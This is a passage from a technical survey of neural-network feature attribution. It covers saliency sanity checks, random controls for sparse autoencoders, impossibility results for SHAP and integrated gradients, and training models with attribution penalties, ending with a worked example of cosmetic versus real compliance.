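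A faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model can still get a low score, although Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a high one. A ripple too small to affect any prediction can change the gradients a lot. Methods that remove features can also give a faithful explanation with a low score, as the cow example shows. A low score on such a model could therefore come from the model or from the method. Removing the same patch from the original and the transformed image helps to tell which. If the output drops by different amounts, a faithful explanation of those removals has to differ too.

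### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the opposite requirement, that explanations change when the model does. They compared heat maps before and after three kinds of change:

- Cascading randomization replaces the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, until nothing learned remains.
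- Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer and keeps the rest.
- Label randomization trains a new network on shuffled labels. The network memorizes over 95% of its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones.

The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided back-propagation had passed the constant-shift test, but its maps hardly changed here, even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided back-propagation's, hardly changed either.

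To show how this can go unnoticed, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, which uses no network, on the same photographs. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. They analyzed a network with one convolutional layer of random filters and attributed the resemblance to convolution. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern changes mainly at edges, so edges stand out before the network has learned anything.

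The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores when they compared the maps. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers if they kept the signs, but without signs the pixel rankings stayed similar and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized many layers. Both methods multiply a slope by the input or its distance from a baseline, so a black background pixel in a digit image gets a score of zero under any weights. The digit's shape therefore remains even when the scores inside it are random.

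### Flaws in the randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should respond to the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change. They first show that randomization conflicts with another test. On 1,000 photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided back-propagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this test, although they had done worse under randomization.

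One cause is noise. The structural similarity index, a common measure of similarity between heat maps, depends on how the two maps vary together within each patch. Two unrelated noise maps don't vary together, so their similarity is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given average brightness and no tendency to vary in opposite directions, uncorrelated maps have the lowest expected similarity. A method that produced random heat maps would therefore rank first, and noisy methods such as the gradient get an advantage unrelated to the model.

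The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of upper weights can make the output depend on it, so the dummy axiom requires the patch's score to stay at zero. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least five times as large as those in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that under random weights, when the larger activations' total contribution is positive, the smaller activations' total exceeds it at most about 6% of the time.

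Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, can also limit how much randomizing that layer changes the model's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. Since the function changed little, a faithful explanation should stay similar.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights of four layers in several ways, and most of the resulting heat maps had correlations between −0.2 and 0.3 with the original. But shuffling the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. This could mean that the method is insensitive to that layer, or that the layer has little effect on the output. Measuring how much the output changed would help tell which.

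The choice of task also matters, because in an ordinary photograph the heat maps may highlight the main object for both trained and random networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The heat maps highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and looked different for random ones. Guided back-propagation and the gradient both passed this version of the test.

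Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. Smooth MPRT averages over samples to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, which avoids both the similarity score and the leftover layers. Pure noise should not score well on this measure, because it is as complex before randomization as after.

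Binder and colleagues seem right to recommend using randomization only to test whether an explanation responds to the weights at all. Their occlusion results are a partial defence of guided back-propagation. Networks often rely on the main object, so a method that outlined the main object for any network would do well when researchers blur the regions it marks. But it would do badly on the network that recognises cows by the grass, where someone most needs an explanation.

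### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Researchers now apply the same idea to sparse autoencoders, small networks used to describe a language model's hidden activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder determines which dictionary entries, called latents, are active, and its decoder holds their directions. To label a latent, researchers show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a description. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active.

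In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random vectors in place of words, so that the same word never had the same representation twice. In the largest model, the description scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

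The descriptions may still have been correct. A random network gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a latent can respond to a single word, and "activates on this word" is then a true description. Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract features, but stayed low in the random networks. They leave open whether autoencoders learn something extra from trained models, and claim only that the usual scores fail to show it.

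Adebayo and colleagues found that guided back-propagation gave nearly the same explanation for trained and random networks. Here the explanations differ but their quality scores stay the same, so the failure is in the evaluation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. Across four standard measures, the best of these baselines came close to normal autoencoders:

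| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline that did best on most measures was only partly random. Its directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. Strictly frozen versions did worse. In one comparison their reconstruction scores were 0.58 and 0.60, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

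A successful edit doesn't establish that the model uses the individual directions. In the editing test, researchers change the latents for "Paris" so that the model outputs Japan as the city's country but still outputs French as its language. Completely random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. The procedure learns which latents to change, and with more than 70,000 directions available, it can often find a combination that works.

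An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong. Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Why explanations need both kinds of test

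A fixed heat map passes every invariance test. Equivariance is slightly harder to satisfy, because the map must move with the image, and a fixed map with a bright centre does not. But a map that gives every pixel the same score is unchanged by any rearrangement of pixels, so its equivariance score is 1 for every image and every network. An edge detector scores just as well when the image moves, and its maps look far more convincing.

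The table applies three of the tests to an image network whose output is exactly unchanged when the image moves.

| Explanation | Uniform shift in pixel values | Moving the image | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every pixel | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Edge detector | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Guided back-propagation | Passes | Passes | Fails the original test |
| Fresh random noise | Fails | Fails | Passes |
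| Gradient | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only the gradient passes all three, but it poorly predicts how the output changes when we remove a feature whose effect has levelled off at the given input.

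## How an explanation can satisfy the axioms and still mislead

People read attributions to learn about a model, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Even when a method provably satisfies the axioms, how much a user can learn from its scores depends on how many different models would have received the same scores.

### All zeros and equal shares

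A method that gives every feature a score of zero, for every network and every input, trivially satisfies dummy, symmetry, linearity and implementation invariance. It fails only completeness and Sensitivity(a), the two axioms that can require a nonzero score.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation trivial if it rules out no functions beyond those the prediction already rules out. Any explanation that doesn't depend on the function is trivial, and so is one that only repeats the prediction, even though it is perfectly faithful.

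Completeness excludes the all-zero method, but not a method that divides $F(x)-F(x')$ equally among all the features. This method also satisfies Sensitivity(a), linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance, yet anyone who knew the two outputs could compute its scores without examining the network. Only the dummy axiom excludes it, because the method gives unused features a share.

### Rising or falling

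Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all these requirements, including dummy, but they can still give very different functions the same score. For example, a model might have one feature $t$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The function $f(t)=t$ rises steadily between them, while a second function rises as $3t$ up to $t=0.5$ and then falls as $2-t$. Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases, even though the second function is falling at the input.

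The table adds two more functions. The last three all change their formula at $t=0.5$.

| Function | Attribution | Effect of lowering $t$ to 0.9 | Effect of lowering $t$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| $3t$, then $2-t$ | 1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| $2t$, then 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $1-t$, then $t$ | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The last function is identical to the first from $t=0.5$ upwards, but its score is 0 because its outputs at the input and the baseline are equal. It would be wrong to conclude from this score that the model ignores the feature. The scores exactly predict the effect of returning the feature to its baseline, but not the effect of a small change.

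No method can avoid this without giving up an axiom. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if a model's output depends on only one feature, the dummy and completeness axioms together fix every score. The other features get zero, so that feature must get the whole difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

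*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to any number of features. The user picks a feature and a distance $\delta$, and asks how the model behaves while the feature stays within $\delta$ of its current value. To look for a spurious feature such as the watermark, the user tests the null hypothesis that the model is constant in that range against the alternative that it varies significantly. For recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a better decision, the two hypotheses are that the output rises with the feature and that it falls.

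The user sees only the attributions $\Phi(f)$. A test is a rule $h$ that turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. If $H_0$ is the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true and $H_1$ the set for which the alternative is true, then

$$\text{specificity}=\inf_{f\in H_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\inf_{f\in H_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value over the set. Specificity is therefore the lowest probability of accepting a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting a false one. Both equal 1 for a perfect test. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability $p$ is guessing at random, with sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$.

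The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks are.
- The question is local. The hypotheses restrict the model only within $\delta$ of the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.

Then every test based on a complete and linear attribution method satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

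so it can't guarantee anything better than random guessing. "Linear" here means that in an additive model, $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. This follows from the usual linearity axiom together with dummy and completeness, so the theorem covers both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

The proof generalizes the rising and falling example. We choose any behaviour for one term within $\delta$ of the input, then extend the term outwards with straight lines. The term's score is its value at the input minus its value at the baseline (or its average value over the baselines, if there are many), so we can choose the lines to produce any score. We build one model where the term's behaviour fits the null hypothesis and another where it fits the alternative. We give the term the same score in both models and keep all other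 terms the same. The two models then have identical attributions, so the test rejects with the same probability $q$ for both. The test's specificity is at most $1-q$ and its sensitivity is at most $q$, so they sum to at most 1.

For example, if a test returns "falling" 90% of the time when the score is 1, it will be correct 90% of the time for the second function in the table but only 10% for the first.

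This impossibility theorem applies to the explanation of a single fixed network, even when the features are independent, whereas the theorem from Caraker and colleagues concerns correlated features and depends on comparing retrained models.

### Results on trained networks

The theorem guarantees only that misleading models exist, and training might never produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and compared features' SHAP and integrated gradients scores with how the networks behaved. They checked whether the output rose or fell as a feature increased (recourse) and whether it changed with the feature at all (spurious features).

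Bilodeau and colleagues found that tests based on either method had sensitivity and specificity close to what random guessing would produce, both for recourse on a wine-quality dataset and for spurious features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but guessing could do as well because one answer was more common than the other. If a network's output rises with a feature in 70% of cases, always answering "rising" is right 70% of the time.

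These were ordinary networks, not built to fool the methods, which makes the result more worrying than the theorem alone. But the experiments tested the scores on local questions, so they don't show that the same scores would fail to predict what happens when a feature returns to its baseline.

### Querying the model directly

The theorem limits tests that use only attributions, so one way around it is to use the model's outputs. To find out whether a model varies with a feature near an input, Bilodeau and colleagues propose evaluating it at many values of the feature within $\delta$. If the model is constant there, the outputs never differ, so the test never rejects a true null hypothesis and its specificity is 1. If the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, then $n$ evaluations give

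$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the scale of variation that the test should detect. With $L=\delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, 44 evaluations are enough for a sensitivity of 99%. That is comparable to the number of points at which integrated gradients needs the slope.

Direct querying has its own drawbacks. The user has to choose a question in advance, and each new question needs new evaluations. Questions about several features at once quickly become infeasible, since trying every combination of 10 values for each of 20 features takes $10^{20}$ evaluations. Some of the altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. Still, for a narrow question such as whether a higher income would help this applicant, it makes little sense to infer the answer from a score when one can change the income and check the model's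 output.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Sensitivity and specificity are defined by the worst model in each set, so one could argue that the theorem has little bearing on typical use. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* responds similarly to criticisms of explanation methods in general. It draws an analogy with toasters, which its author thinks do more good than harm despite once getting an electric shock from one. In the author's experience, different explanation methods also usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model.

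Agreement between methods shows only that they are consistent with each other. In the one-feature example, all complete methods agree on a score that doesn't reveal the direction. The experiments are also evidence that the problem isn't limited to contrived models. A possible failure is no reason to abandon a method, as the toaster argument concludes, but for local questions the failures seem too common to treat as exceptions.

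### Are local questions the right ones?

A bank may want to know how much of the gap between an applicant's score and the average score to assign to each of the applicant's features. The direction of a small change is irrelevant to that task, so a defender of completeness could fairly say that the theorem tests attributions for something they were never meant to show. But people often use attributions for other purposes. As Günther and colleagues point out, a doctor may read SHAP values as a guide to what would happen to the patient if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

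Giving up completeness only partly helps. The gradient, which is not complete, correctly separates the rising function from the falling one. But Günther and colleagues prove that if we know only that a function stays within some tiny distance of a linear one, its gradient at a single point gives no reliable information about its predictions elsewhere. This is because a ripple that barely changes the function's predictions can give the slope almost any value.

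Fokkema (2023) proves another limit that doesn't depend on completeness. No attribution method can always be both robust, so that small changes in the input never cause large changes in the scores, and recourse sensitive, which roughly means that the scores point towards a change that would help the user. For example, suppose a person can get a loan by moving a feature far enough either up or down. Just below the midpoint they can reach only the lower region, and just above it only the upper one. The score must therefore switch from negative to positive at the midpoint. If it jumps, it isn't robust, and if it passes through zero, it recommends no change there. One solution is to report a set of attributions instead of a single one.

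### How simple a model has to be

Linear models escape the theorem, because dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its weight, which describes small and large changes equally well. Models that are nearly linear escape too. For one feature that moves from 0 to 1, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\big|\,\text{score}-F'(1)\,\big|\le \frac{M}{2},$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative, a measure of curvature. A function with a score of 1 can therefore be falling at the input only if its curvature exceeds 2 somewhere. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves a version for many features. If a method satisfies dummy, completeness and linearity, and similar functions always get similar scores, then its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error that shrinks with the curvature.

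The curvature has to be small relative to the scores. The earlier two-feature example in which SHAP credits the wrong feature belongs to a family from *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). The two outputs for $x_1=0$ are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, and the earlier example has $\alpha=\tfrac14$. The wrongly credited feature gets a score of $\alpha$ and the other gets 0. Shrinking $\alpha$ makes the function change as slowly as we like, but the scores shrink too and still rank the features in the wrong order. Létoffé and colleagues show that such failures also occur in models with a limit on how fast the output can change, and in arbitrarily smooth ones.

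Decision trees show how prior knowledge of a model's simplicity can make an explanation useful. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, for some finite samples of inputs, it rules out a pattern of predictions that the original prediction allowed. They prove that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can isolate any other point in a tiny region and predict anything there without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ regions, so it can do this for only a limited number of points.

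The same is true of additive models, which the practitioners' essay cites as a success for SHAP. SHAP values plotted across a dataset trace each feature's curve. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models if each curve can be a tree of unlimited depth, even given any finite number of explanations. Both claims are correct, because the plot is accurate at the plotted points, but a reader who connects them assumes that the curve is smooth in between, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of the model.

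### When zeros do justify dropping a feature

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can discard a feature the function depends on, even when the feature's average is exactly zero. In their example, the data lie on a ring and the function depends on both coordinates, but the SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point of the ring. Interventional SHAP also uses the function's outputs at combinations of coordinates that lie off the ring, and they chose those outputs so that the terms in the first coordinate's SHAP value cancel.

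The cancellation can't occur at every combination of feature values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of the features' individual values, the function doesn't depend on that feature anywhere among those combinations. They also prove an approximate version: if the feature's SHAP values are small on average, removing it has little effect. To use this result, an analyst can shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, even when it doesn't closely match the exact values.

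## Training a model to satisfy a requirement, and two ways it can comply

A developer who dislikes a model's explanations can retrain the model until they change. The usual way is attribution regularization, which adds a penalty on the attributions to the training loss, the number that training tries to minimize:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(A(F_\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L_{\text{task}}$ measures its prediction errors, and $A(F_\theta)$ is the list of attributions on the training examples. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero when the attributions meet the requirement and grows as they depart from it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Losses that require a heat map to move with its image have the same form; *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one.

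### The gradient of a gradient

Training repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small amount to reduce a loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Many attributions are built from gradients with respect to the inputs. Training a model to satisfy a requirement on these attributions therefore involves computing how the input gradients change with the weights, which is a gradient of a gradient. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalized input gradients in 1992 to help networks generalize, and called the method double backpropagation.

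Suppose two features are always equal in the data and a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ starts from $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. Its input gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so a penalty for unequal credit could be $(w_1-w_2)^2$. The slopes of this penalty in $w_1$ and $w_2$ are always opposite, starting at 2 and −2, so each training step lowers $w_1$ and raises $w_2$ by the same amount. The sum of the weights stays at 1, so the predictions on the data never change. Training stops when both weights are ½, and the model then uses both features. A linear model with the right predictions can remove the penalty only in this way, but a neural network can also remove it in another way.

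### What training can and can't improve

An axiom describes how a method behaves on every function, while training produces a single function. Integrated gradients satisfies dummy, symmetry, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance on any ordinary network, trained or not. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) note in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* that integrated gradients still satisfies the axioms on models trained with their method, as it does on any other trained model. A penalty for violating completeness would have no effect, because it would be zero from the first step, apart from numerical error.

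Penalties can only change properties that depend on the model, such as whether neighbouring pixels get similar scores, whether scores stay stable under a tiny change to the input, whether two methods agree, and whether features that are interchangeable in the data get equal credit. The symmetry axiom doesn't require equal credit in that last case, so a penalty that encourages it adds a preference about which model to train.

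### Attribution priors and expected gradients

In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) call such a penalty an attribution prior because it expresses a prior belief about how a model should use its features. They credit the first one to Andrew Ross and colleagues, who penalized the gradients of features that a person had marked as irrelevant. But a gradient can be zero where an important feature's effect has levelled off, so a gradient penalty may miss that feature.

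Penalizing integrated gradients avoids this problem but is slow, since each attribution needs gradients at many points. Erion and colleagues cite one case in which training took up to 30 times as long as usual. Their alternative, expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with an average over the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;t\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\right].$$

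We estimate it by picking a random training example $x'$ as the baseline, picking a random point on the line from $x'$ to the input, and computing one gradient there. A single estimate is very noisy, but much of the noise averages out over many training steps. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example at each step was enough. The noise doesn't average out completely, because most penalties square the scores or take their absolute values, so noise increases the penalty. With enough draws, the method satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients, and the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baselines.

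One of their priors is an equal-credit penalty for genes:

$$\Omega=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2 .$$

$W_{ij}$ is the strength of the known interaction between genes $i$ and $j$, and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average absolute score of gene $i$ over all samples. A model trained with this penalty to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs did better on held-out responses than every alternative they tried. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the gene network with a random one, and also when they applied the penalty to plain gradients.

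Better predictions on new patients mean that the model itself changed, not just its explanations. But they don't show that the model relies equally on related genes, even though its scores suggest it does. Testing that would require altering the genes one at a time.

Another prior penalizes differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but cut accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. Erion and colleagues had chosen the $\lambda$ that gave the smallest penalty among models within 10% of the original accuracy. When they allowed a loss of only 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

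### Networks without bias terms

Instead of making the attribution cheaper to estimate, one can choose a network for which it is cheap to compute exactly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, do this by removing the biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer. If the activation functions are ReLUs or similar and the pooling is of a standard kind, then doubling the input doubles the output:

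$$F(\alpha x)=\alpha F(x)\quad\text{for every }\alpha\ge0 .$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. It is therefore constant along the line from an all-zero baseline to the input, and there is nothing to average:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input takes only one backward pass to compute. It usually violates completeness, but on these networks it satisfies all the axioms that integrated gradients does, because no constant terms are left to account for part of the output.

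Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers, each with and without bias terms, on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the share of test images whose true label was among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

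Hesse and colleagues call the increase in error marginal. That is fair for the first two models, but ResNet-50's error rate rises from 7.4% to 8.9%, which means about a fifth more mistakes.

Using the bias-free network saves a lot of computation. In an experiment on predicting ten-year survival from medical records, expected gradients needed about 32 draws per example to work as well for training as the bias-free network's exact scores, and worked slightly better with more. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues estimate that training with 32 draws would take about 130 times as long.

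The restrictions matter more for some data than for others. A bias-free network must output zero for an all-zero input, and the baseline must also be zero, so features close to zero tend to receive little attribution. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number never changes the predicted class. This is useful for photographs, because changing the contrast doesn't affect the classification, but it would be odd for a patient's laboratory results, where doubling every reading ought to matter.

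### Penalties on changes in attributions

A change to a photograph that people can't see may rearrange its heat map while leaving the label the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, train against this by minimizing

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the task loss and $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ divides the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. The double bars mean that we add up the absolute values. Each training step first searches for the nearby image with the largest total and then adjusts the weights to reduce that total.

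Completeness links this penalty to adversarial training, an older technique for making predictions robust. If we add up the scores themselves instead of their absolute values, the total is $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. If the penalty used this sum, with $\lambda=1$, the whole expression would become the largest loss on any nearby image, which is what adversarial training minimizes. Taking absolute values prevents a score of +3 for one pixel from cancelling −3 for another, which can make a plain sum small even when the attributions change a lot.

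Chen and colleagues tested the result by attacking the heat maps of flower photographs and counting how many of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overlap was 8% for an ordinary network, 56% after adversarial training and 66% with the best version of their attribution penalty. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87%, 84% and 82% respectively. Most of the improvement came with making the predictions robust, and the attribution penalty added less.

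Training also only partly met the requirement. On handwritten digits, the task loss ended near 1 while the penalty was still between 10 and 20. Training became unstable with deeper networks, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the second derivatives.

Sarkar and colleagues add two more penalties. One concentrates the credit for the correct class on a few pixels and spreads the credit for the runner-up class evenly. The other penalizes changes more heavily at pixels with high scores. The overlap rose from 66% to 70% on flowers and from 72% to 82% on pictures of clothing.

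To check quality, they compared their heat maps with those of an ordinarily trained network and found a rank correlation of 0.90 on flowers, against 0.80 for Chen and colleagues' method. It is doubtful that a higher correlation is better, because a faithful heat map should change if retraining changed what the network relies on.

An explicit penalty may not be necessary. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) show that ordinary gradient descent can produce stable attributions with almost no extra computation. They explain this by a connection between the curvature of the loss in the weights and the curvature of the function in the inputs. They also prove that the benefit often doesn't extend to attributions based on standard attention weights.

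Chen and colleagues point out that a robust attribution isn't necessarily correct. Stability is a form of consistency, which is mostly what these experiments measure.

### Making two explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, address disagreement between attribution methods by training the model until they agree. Their loss, called PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), rewards correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction:

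$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\big[\mu\,s+(1-\mu)\,p\big].$$

Here $p$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores, $s$ is the correlation between their rankings, and $\mu$ sets the balance between $p$ and $s$. Ranks jump when two scores cross, so they provide no useful gradient for training, and the software uses a smooth approximation of the ranking instead.

They chose the gradient and integrated gradients as the two methods and trained small networks on three tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. On new housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that the loss did not use. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around an input, it rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data,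 the network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

The methods might have agreed because their scores had become uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often one ranked among the five highest-scoring features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. Random scores would give a rate above 98%. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the rate fell from 43.1% to below 1%.

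This rules out the crudest failure, but the test covers only features that a good model has no reason to use. It doesn't show that the methods divide credit correctly among the features the model does use. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that more agreement does not inherently make a model more interpretable.

If the gradient at the input matches the average gradient along the path from the baseline, the function is probably close to linear along that path. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks did become closer to linear as $\lambda$ increased. But when they made networks more linear by penalizing large weights instead, agreement hardly improved.

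That is less strange than it seems, because the gradient and integrated gradients can rank features in opposite orders even for a linear function, as they did for $3x_1+2x_2+5$.

### Two models with the same equal scores

We can now return to the data in which $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, with the model $f=x_1$ and a penalty on the squared difference between the two features' scores. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the gradient and integrated gradients both give $(1,0)$, so the penalty is 1. A neural network could remove it by becoming either of these models:

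$$\begin{aligned}\text{Model A:}\quad f_A&=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\\ \text{Model B:}\quad f_B&=x_1+\varepsilon\tanh\!\left(\frac{x_2-x_1}{2\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=0.01 .\end{aligned}$$

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1 on the right and −1 on the left. When $x_1=x_2$, the extra term in Model B is zero, so both models make the same predictions as $f$ on all the data and have the same task loss.

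The slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so when the features are equal, the extra term has a slope of $\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}=\tfrac12$ in $x_2$ and $-\tfrac12$ in $x_1$. Adding the slope of 1 that $x_1$ already had gives Model B a gradient of (½, ½). The $\varepsilon$ cancels, so even a tiny extra term has this effect. The features are equal all along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so integrated gradients also gives (½, ½).

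Setting one feature to zero separates the models. For Model B, $f_B(0,1)=0.01$ and $f_B(1,0)=0.99$, after rounding.

| At the input (1, 1) | Original $f$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Drop in output when $x_1$ is 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Drop in output when $x_2$ is 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0.99, 0.01) |

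Training changed what Model A relies on, and its new scores correctly predict both drops. In Model B, almost nothing changed except the gradient. Its output stays within 0.01 of $x_1$ at every input, and its slopes are back to about 0.99 and 0.01 once the two features are 0.05 apart. The original scores of $(1,0)$ were faithful, so the consistency in Model B is cosmetic, because the penalty replaced a faithful explanation with equal scores that are right only about tiny changes.

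Model B doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for features that play equal roles but also allows it for features that don't. Swapping the features in Model B changes the output from 0.99 at $(1,0)$ to 0.01 at $(0,1)$, so the function isn't symmetric and the axiom doesn't apply to it.

Neither of the designs that make attributions cheaper would exclude this kind of model. Expected gradients draws its baselines from the data, where the features are always equal, so every line it uses gives both features the same credit. Removing biases doesn't help either, because the bias-free function

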